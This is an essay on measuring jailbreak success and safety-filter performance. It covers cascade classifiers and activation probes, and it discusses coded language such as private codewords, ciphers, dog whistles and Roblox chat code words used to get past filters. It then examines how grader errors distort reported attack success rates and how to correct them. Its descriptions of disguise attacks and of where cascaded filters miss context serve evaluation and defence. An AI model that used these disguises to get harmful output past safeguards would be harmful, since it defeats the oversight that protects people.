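The two-stage system saves money by first screening exchanges with a smaller classifier, which costs about a third as much as the main one and passes on roughly 10% of exchanges to it. The total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43% of the cost of running the main classifier on everything. Newer models and faster software saved even more, accounting for a threefold reduction out of the total of 5.4.

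In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe needs very little extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

A cascade like this can catch only what its first stage passes on. If the first stage reads a blue soup recipe as soup, the recipe never reaches the second stage, which has the whole conversation and could correct the mistake. The first stage therefore needs the context too. A probe has an advantage here, since a model that writes in code must be using the definition somehow, and its activations may contain some trace of it. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than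 two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe evidently picks up something different, though they didn't test whether that includes codes.

Google has also deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper studies only the user's input and leaves the model's output for later work. An input filter can process both a definition and the request that uses it, but it can't detect whether the model complied.

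Probes trained on short prompts also did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of words dilutes a short harmful passage. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest score at any point in the text. That method suits passages that are harmful in themselves, but the sentence that defines "blue soup" is not one of them, so the probe would depend on the model carrying the definition forward to the later request. Their methods also did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

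### How much accuracy a disguise costs

A disguised reply that gets past the filter may still be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used two attacks that scatter the question and disguise the answer. The model got 74.2% of the questions right without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack left the model with about 15% of its usual advantage over guessing, and the second left it with about half.

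The experiment didn't test codewords, so neither figure measures how much one would reduce the model's performance. A reader could decode the output of both attacks without the prompt, and both also scattered the question, so the model may have misread what it was asked. Renaming one drink in a recipe leaves the rest in ordinary English and should impair the model much less than disguising the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues similarly conclude from the gap between the two attacks that attackers can probably find disguises that impair the model less.

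A model's compliance in code is therefore poor evidence that its help is useful. Rubrics partly address this by requiring detail, but one that checks only for a ratio of juice to water will credit a wrong ratio as readily as a right one. An evaluator could use the same code to ask the model harmless questions with known answers, as with GPQA, and publish its accuracy next to the attack success rate. Multiplying the two would be a mistake, because a model may find the harmless questions easier or harder than the harmful ones.

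In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model past its safeguards). The scale takes the quality of the output into account. One of its four scores measures how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools. That score drops if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick out the working ones. A jailbreak that scores zero on this measure gets the lowest rating, however reliably it gets past the filter.

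### Dog whistles

People also use coded language with each other, and platforms were filtering it long before chatbots. A dog whistle is a phrase that means one thing to the general public and something more to an in-group. A harmless example is "wonder-working power". Evangelical Christians recognize it as a sign that the speaker is one of them, but most other people don't notice it.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected 340 dog whistles, many of them hateful, and used some to audit Google's Perspective. They took 237 templates for hateful sentences and filled the slot for a group's name with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, which gave 7,665 sentences. Perspective scored the dog-whistle versions lower on average than the others for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. This held for racist, antisemitic and transphobic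 terms.

Whether those lower scores are errors depends on the standard. Perspective estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. Most readers don't know the hidden meaning, so a low score may correctly predict their reaction but be wrong if the standard is what the in-group understands. Slurs also scored lower on average than ordinary group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some of them as referring to groups. Its unfamiliarity with the terms may explain much of the dog-whistle result too. The sentences are artificial, with no speaker or thread, so the audit doesn't show how many real dog whistles Perspective let through.

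Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 what the terms meant. With no hint, it gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers. When the prompt explained what a dog whistle is and asked what the term "secretly" means, it did so in 54.3%. Telling a grader to look for a code might therefore help an evaluator who suspects one but doesn't know it. The grader might then also find codes in innocent text, but this experiment couldn't test for that because it included no innocent uses of the same phrases.

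Recent models still miss a lot of coded language. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two people mark the coded expressions in 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a post contained any code 78.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for always answering "no". It found 48% of the individual expressions. Giving the model a description of 11 ways people encode meaning raised those figures to 84.3% and 62%, but the share of the expressions it flagged that were actually coded fell from 79% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 82.2% of posts correctly without the description and gained only one point with it.

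Nearly half of these posts contained a code because the researchers searched for likely terms. Codes are rarer in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the posts the model flagged there would contain none. A coded post may be harmless, so this tests whether the model notices codes rather than whether it can grade harm.

### Code words in Roblox chat

*An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* describes some code words that got their meaning from the messages just before them, unlike a dog whistle, which a whole community understands. The researchers recorded the public chat of four games and extracted about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox replaces forbidden text with hash signs before other players see it, and had done so in about 88,000 of these messages. To learn how people respond to the filter, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose text it had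 masked at least seven times.

If the filter bans "lemonade" and a player writes "you smell of lemonade", everyone else sees "you smell of" followed by hash signs. If the player then writes "yes, you L", the other players can work out what L means from the masked message, even though nobody has defined it. In two of the study's three published examples, the filter's mask was part of the context that revealed the code word's meaning.

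These cases are milder than the blue soup example. Every code word the researchers found stood for a swear word or an insult, and some were common abbreviations that a filter could learn without any context. Nobody set up a private definition to pass on dangerous instructions. In the messages the researchers read, users more often split a forbidden phrase over several lines, which also defeats a filter that checks one message at a time.

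The researchers conclude that Roblox mostly filters each message on its own. They inferred this from the messages that got through, since they couldn't see the filter's input. They recommend checking a window of conversation instead. Doing that for every player would take too much computing, so they suggest reserving the slower, more careful check for players whose messages the filter has already masked many times. This is another kind of cascade, with a player's record as the first stage, so it would miss a new player whose coded messages get past the filter.

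The researchers couldn't determine how much harm the filter missed. They used an open-weight language model to search for unsafe chat in blocks of 50 messages. On 2,000 blocks that people had labelled, the model caught 71% of the unsafe ones, and only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. Manual checks could remove false alarms but not recover the missed blocks, so the researchers treat their findings as a lower bound. The 71% also depends on what the labellers understood, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some of the players' slang. If both the labellers and the model miss a code word's harmful meaning, the message counts as safe and correctly passed.

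### Misses that nobody counts

Live services, unlike constructed tests, involve people who use codes to get past a real filter and adapt when it stops them. Harmless messages also appear in their natural proportion, so the false alarms are realistic. The operator can calculate precision by having people review what the filter flagged. Calculating recall also requires knowing how many harmful messages the filter missed, and those are among the much larger number it passed.

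Reviewers can check a random sample of the conversations a filter passed, but this takes a lot of reading. If one passed conversation in 100,000 is harmful, they have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They would also have to recognise the coded language in it.

A filter's refusal rate describes only the conversations it processes, and some traffic may never reach it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026.

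Recent reports from developers are more exact about false alarms than about misses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. That figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the filter now lets through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a deliberately wide safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters, which block some harmless requests to make misses less likely. It also reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

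In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers with an automated red-teaming system, using the same eight questions as its bounty programme. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and it took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Discovery rates for human red-teamers, including the 13 and the 2, may therefore greatly understate how many weaknesses a filter has. Anthropic didn't state in its update how many of the automated attacks relied on coded replies.

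## How grader errors change reported attack success rates

People can label a fixed set of test replies and check any number of graders against the labels, whereas the operator of a live filter can rarely count its misses. Wan and colleagues compared eight graders on 1,040 labelled replies to one kind of attack, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The human annotator counted 4.2% of the Llama 2 replies and 5.0% of the Llama 3 replies as successful attacks. The graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes came from the same 520 Llama 3 replies.

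### Two graders with opposite conclusions

The grader that gave Llama 3 1.9% is a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful test requests. It put Llama 2 at 4.4%, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation put Llama 2 at 3.5% and Llama 3 at 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look less safe. The human labels show almost no difference between the two models. Significance testing would not have helped, because only OpenAI Moderation's gap survived a correction for multiple comparisons, and that grader agreed least with the annotator.

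The two errors had different causes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama 3 replies, 32 of which were refusals.

All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly always that the attack had failed. The other 112 replies contained 39 of the 48 real successes. High overall agreement between graders is weak evidence that a reported success rate is accurate, because most of the agreement is on easy failures. The reported rate also depends on the scoring cutoff, and it fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when Wan and colleagues counted only the 1–5 judge's top score as a success, instead of 3 and above.

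Large differences did survive. Every grader put a second, much stronger attack at least 58 percentage points above the first.

Papers often leave these choices unexplained. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm, 23 took one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the grading model, and 23 gave none (some papers did more than one of these). Wan and colleagues searched for papers in June 2025, so more recent practice may be better.

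### Checks against human labels

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three small general models on 596 replies, each labelled by three people. The published figures imply that about 270 of the replies, or 45%, were harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published grading methods on two human-labelled sets, using the same underlying model for the five methods that need one. One set has 330 replies. None is an outright refusal, and 73 are successful attacks.

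The table shows how Gao's four graders and three of Mu's six performed on that set. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that the grader flags. Some figures are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Grader | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate | Measured success rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 16% | 53% | 45% |
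| Gao | Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 45% |
| Gao | Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 1% | 3% | 45% |
| Mu | JADES | 87% | 92% | 4% | 23% | 22% |
| Mu | StrongREJECT | 81% | 89% | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| Mu | JailbreakBench judge | 65% | 75% | 12% | 26% | 22% |

Gao's three general models rarely flagged a harmless reply, but two of them missed most of the harmful ones. On the same 596 replies, a study could have reported a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. The three models are small, and Gao didn't tune their prompt, so a strong current model may miss less. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, since the replies come from the set its developers built to validate it.

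Mu's results show that the grading method matters even when the model doesn't change. JADES, which did best, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the replies it flagged were failed attacks. JADES's developers built one of Mu's two test sets, but JADES came first on the other too.

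Gao also tested whether changes that leave the harmful content intact could flip a correct verdict from harmful to safe. Simple changes to the surrounding text flipped 57% to 100% of the general models' correct detections and 3.4% of the classifier's. An attack that requires access to the classifier's weights flipped 21 of 30.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, found the worst results for graders. It collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. People judged 1,437 of the replies (22%) harmful. (The paper's text says 78%, apparently because it swaps the harmful and harmless percentages.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four established graders were right only slightly more than half the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on replies to unmodified requests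 ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

Gao found an accuracy of 90% for the same classifier. Much of the difference comes from how the replies were selected. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. Their set therefore leaves out the easy cases that raise accuracy elsewhere. The results are a good reason to be cautious about treating a flag as proof of harm, but they can't show how much harm the first grader missed, since nobody labelled the replies it didn't flag.

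Some audits instead find that graders miss successful attacks. On 600 human-labelled attempts, the grader used in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, though its false alarm rate was only 2.3%.

### One flagged reply out of many

Studies often count an attack on a request as successful if the grader flags any of the replies. Each attempt then adds another chance of a false alarm, as each turn of a conversation does, and there can be far more attempts than turns. Schwinn and colleagues tested one attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one of their comparisons, its graded success rate was the highest of all the attacks, but it became the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision on that attack.

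They recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. This reduces overcounting but would worsen undercounting for coded replies, since a grader that rarely recognises the code may never flag a second reply.

The number of attempts also changes what the rate means, even with a perfect grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any attack. Refusal-phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, and a judge with a detailed rubric counted 25. A model that refuses 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different rates, both correct, if one allows 100 attempts and the other allows only one.

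### How much the judge's wording matters

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' replies to 400 HarmBench requests, using 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm. Depending on the prompt, it classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful. Even among three prompts with the same structure and style, the rate for one model varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

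DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model and MiniMax M2 as the safest under nearly every prompt, but models in the middle often changed places. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the test. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10. The overall rate, averaged over the six models, moved by about 12 points, and no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. Prompt wording seems to matter most where reasonable people could disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

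The study has no human labels, so it can't show which of the 12 prompts was the most accurate. A rate published from a single prompt still depends on that prompt's wording as well as the model's behaviour. Other choices, such as whether several judges have to agree, as in *MT-JailBench*, can affect the rate even more.

### Correcting the rate

If an evaluator knows a grader's precision and recall on the test in question, the true success rate follows from arithmetic. As before, *H* is the number of harmful outputs the grader flags, *M* its misses, *F* its false alarms and *N* the number of attempts. The observed rate is (*H* + *F*)/*N*. Multiplying by precision, *H*/(*H* + *F*), removes the false alarms and leaves *H*/*N*. Dividing by recall, *H*/(*H* + *M*), adds the misses back and gives (*H* + *M*)/*N*. Therefore:

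true rate = observed rate × precision / recall.

Suppose a test produces 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful in plain language and 100 are harmful in coded language. The grader flags 90% of the plain ones, 20% of the coded ones, and 5% of the 800 harmless replies.

| Replies | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 100 | 90 |
| Harmful, coded | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 |

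The observed attack success rate is 15%. The grader's precision is 110/150, or about 73%, so multiplying the observed rate by precision alone gives 11%. Its recall is 110/200, or 55%, and dividing 11% by 0.55 gives the true rate, 20%.

Schwinn and colleagues multiply the reported success rate by the grader's precision alone, and Gao recommends doing the same. This gives the share of attempts that are both harmful and flagged, which is a lower limit on the true rate. The result is close to the true rate when the grader has high recall, as the HarmBench classifier does in Gao's test, where the correction lowers its estimate from 53% to 44%. When the grader has low recall, the correction makes the estimate worse. It lowers Qwen2.5-7B's estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, when the true rate is 45%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not account for low recall.

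Misses and false alarms canceled out for the 1–5 judge. The formula also shows that this happens when precision equals recall, whether both are 95% or both are 20%.

A grader's precision depends on how common harm is, so a value measured on one test can give a wrong estimate of the true rate on another. Suppose the grader in the example, with a recall of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%, runs on another test where only 2% of replies are harmful. It flags 6% of all replies, and its precision is about 18%. An evaluator who reused the old precision of 73% would estimate the true rate as 8% instead of 2%.

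A second version of the correction avoids this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. With *r* for recall and *f* for the false alarm rate, it is:

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This gives (0.15 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 20% for the first test and (0.06 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 2% for the second. Lee and colleagues also show that the raw rate overstates the true rate when the true rate is below *f*/(*f* + 1 − *r*), and understates it above that point. With *f* at 5%, that point is 33% for a recall of 0.9 but only about 6% for a recall of 0.2. At a true rate of 20%, the same grader would therefore overcount plain harm and undercount coded harm.

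### When a correction is too uncertain to use

When the estimates of *r* and *f* are close together, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so a small error in either estimate causes a large error in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability.

Suppose the 1,000 replies in the example consist of 500 plain and 500 coded ones, with 100 harmful replies in each group. For each group, people label 50 harmful and 100 harmless replies from a separate set to estimate the grader's recall and false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 13% to 26% in the plain group and 0% to about 48% in the coded group.

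If the same people labelled 150 of the coded test replies at random without the grader, their interval would be about 14% to 26%. For the same number of human labels, using a grader this weak gives a worse estimate of the rate than using no grader. Lee and colleagues also find that human labels alone can be more reliable for some combinations of true rate, recall and false alarm rate.

When a grader flags nothing, multiplying the reported rate by any correction still gives zero, but the result can still limit the true rate if the grader's recall is known. If a grader with a recall of 0.2 flags none of 100 replies, the true rate is probably below about 15%. With 10,000 replies, the limit would be about 0.15%. Zhang and colleagues' claim, in their study of a food-ordering agent, that a rate near zero is uninformative when recall is about 0.2 is therefore a little too strong. But these limits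 assume that every harmful reply has a one-in-five chance of being caught. If the grader catches plain harm but never harm written in a particular code, grading more replies will not reveal the coded harm.

### Why plain-text error rates do not carry over

Researchers usually validate a grader on whatever labelled replies are available, and most of those are in plain language. Using the resulting error rates to correct a coded test can make the result less accurate. In the example, the true rate is 20% in both groups. Assuming a 5% false alarm rate in both, the grader flags 110 of the 500 plain replies (22%) and 40 of the 500 coded ones (8%), so the code seems to make the model much safer. Correcting the coded group with the plain recall of 0.9 gives (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. This corrected figure looks more trustworthy than the raw 8%, but it is further from the true rate.

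Lee and colleagues show that their estimator stays unbiased when the labelled set and the test set differ in how common harm is. That result can't hold when the difference changes the grader's recall or false alarm rate, as a code does. If a grader recognises 90% of plainly written lemonade recipes, we still don't know how often it recognises one that calls lemonade "blue soup".

Averaging recall over plain and coded replies doesn't solve the problem either, because the average depends on what share of the harmful replies are coded. With the recalls in the example, overall recall is 55% when half of the harmful replies are coded and 83% when a tenth are.

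The problem arises even without codes. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 (77% recall) but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3 (38%). Pooling the two models gives a precision of 82% and a recall of 56%. Correcting each model's attack success rate with these pooled figures gives 6.4% for Llama 2 and 2.8% for Llama 3, whereas the human labels give 4.2% and 5.0%. The average over both models now matches the human labels, but the models are still ranked in the wrong order, and the estimate for Llama 2 has gone from nearly correct to clearly too high.

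A large benchmark's published figures show the same thing. Maple and colleagues calibrated their grader on 859 human-labelled replies and found that it missed 16.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of the replies to attacks. That total is too low for the grader to have flagged 37.9% of the harmless replies there, so the correction gives an impossible true rate of about −42%. The grader must have flagged a much smaller share of harmless replies in the benchmark than in calibration, probably because the two sets contain different mixtures of replies. The calibration replies came from only 15 requests and included none from two of the benchmark's attacks.

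Maple and colleagues accept that their absolute rates are imprecise and rely on comparisons between models, reasoning that an error common to all models partly cancels. They also acknowledge that errors may vary between models and attacks. Errors would vary this way if one model used a code fluently and another couldn't follow it. Their grader tries to decode replies before scoring them, but they say it may have failed to decode some.

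The obvious remedy is to label a sample of the replies that the study measures. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) argues that, in content moderation, a convenient validation set gives the wrong correction if errors vary with the type of item, so the labelled sample should come from the same sampling design as the main measurement.

The people who label the sample also need the definition. Suppose the labellers in the example see only the replies and mark all 100 coded recipes as harmless. Their labels would give the grader a precision of 60% and a recall of 90%, and the correction would return 15% × 0.6/0.9 = 10%, which matches the labellers' count but is half the true rate. The 20 coded recipes that the grader caught would be counted as false alarms.

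### How coded tests come to be overcounted

Graders' low recall on coded replies suggests that published success rates for coded attacks are too low. Other errors may push the rates too high, because a model that misreads a coded request often gives a reply that is neither a refusal nor harmful, and a grader may count that reply as a success.

Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme case. They sent 50 harmful requests to three models in languages the models had little training data for, and translated the replies into English. Of the 150 combinations of request and model, refusal-phrase matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and the rubric judge counted 4 (2.7%). Of the eight attacks they tested, this was the most effective according to the first two graders but the least effective according to the third.

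They then read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model evidently mistook translation for the task. If a user asks for a lemonade recipe in a language the model barely knows and it replies "How do I make lemonade?", the reply contains neither a recipe nor a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the rubric judge against human labels, so its 2.7% may not be the true figure. That judge wasn't always the strictest grader. On another attack, it found 56 successes in 150, while the trained classifier found none. A foreign language is a public code, but a model can respond to a private cipher in the same way, and a judge that mostly detects non-refusal will count that response as a success.

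A coded test overcounts harmful replies when the grader's false alarms outnumber its misses, and undercounts them when there are fewer false alarms than misses. The coded group in the example has 100 harmful replies and 400 harmless ones, and the grader's recall is 0.2. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the observed rate is 8%. At 20%, the grader flags 20 harmful replies and 80 harmless ones, so the observed rate matches the true rate of 20% even though four out of five flags are wrong. At 30%, the observed rate is 28%. A cipher that the model follows badly could easily push the false alarm rate this high, because many of the harmless replies would be confused answers instead of refusals. A simple codeword that the model follows well would produce few confused answers, so misses would probably outnumber false alarms.

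An evaluator therefore can't treat the measured rate for coded replies as either a lower or an upper limit on the true rate. Reporting results under more than one grader, as Wan and colleagues suggest, can show that a conclusion depends on the choice of grader, but it doesn't establish whether the rate is too high or too low. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their graders agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Similarly, graders that all lack the definition of blue soup will all mark the recipe as harmless.

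They also suggested keeping only the requests on which graders are most accurate, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. In a coded test, this filter could remove the replies the test was designed to measure.

### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the study states what it counted. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to describe their criterion for harm, including how it treats compliance and harmful consequence. They also ask for the grader's prompt, version and cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues add to this list the number of attempts allowed per request and whether the rate is a share of requests or of replies. Given Zhang's results, the range of rates across several wordings of the grader's prompt would be more informative than a single rate.

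For coded replies, the study also needs to state what text the grader received. "We used GPT-4o as a judge" leaves open whether the judge saw the reply alone, the request in plain words, the earlier turns, a definition or a decoded version. If the judge never had the definition, a low attack success rate mostly reflects its failure to recognize harmful replies. If the evaluator decoded the replies first, the study should also report the decoder's error rate.

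The grader's error rates for coded replies should be measured on coded replies and reported separately from its error rates for plain ones. The human labels have to include replies that the grader passed, but a small sample can be enough when harm is common. In the example, the grader passes 460 of the 500 coded replies, and 80 of those 460 are harmful, so a random sample of 100 passed replies would contain about 17 misses.

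Researchers should give the labellers the definition and report that they did. They should also report how many people labelled each reply and how often those people agreed. Maple and colleagues, for example, had nine people label 40 replies, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, and then had one person label the rest.

Harmless requests in the same code are the best check on false alarms. If a grader flags a third of a model's replies to coded requests for tomato soup, its verdicts on the coded lemonade requests need a large correction. Evaluators should also count confused replies separately.

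Raw counts are more useful than percentages. A reader who has the hits, misses, false alarms and correctly passed replies for each model and type of reply can calculate every rate in this section, and can apply a different correction if the original turns out to be wrong. The breakdown of the HarmBench classifier's errors by model was possible only because Wan and colleagues published enough of these counts.
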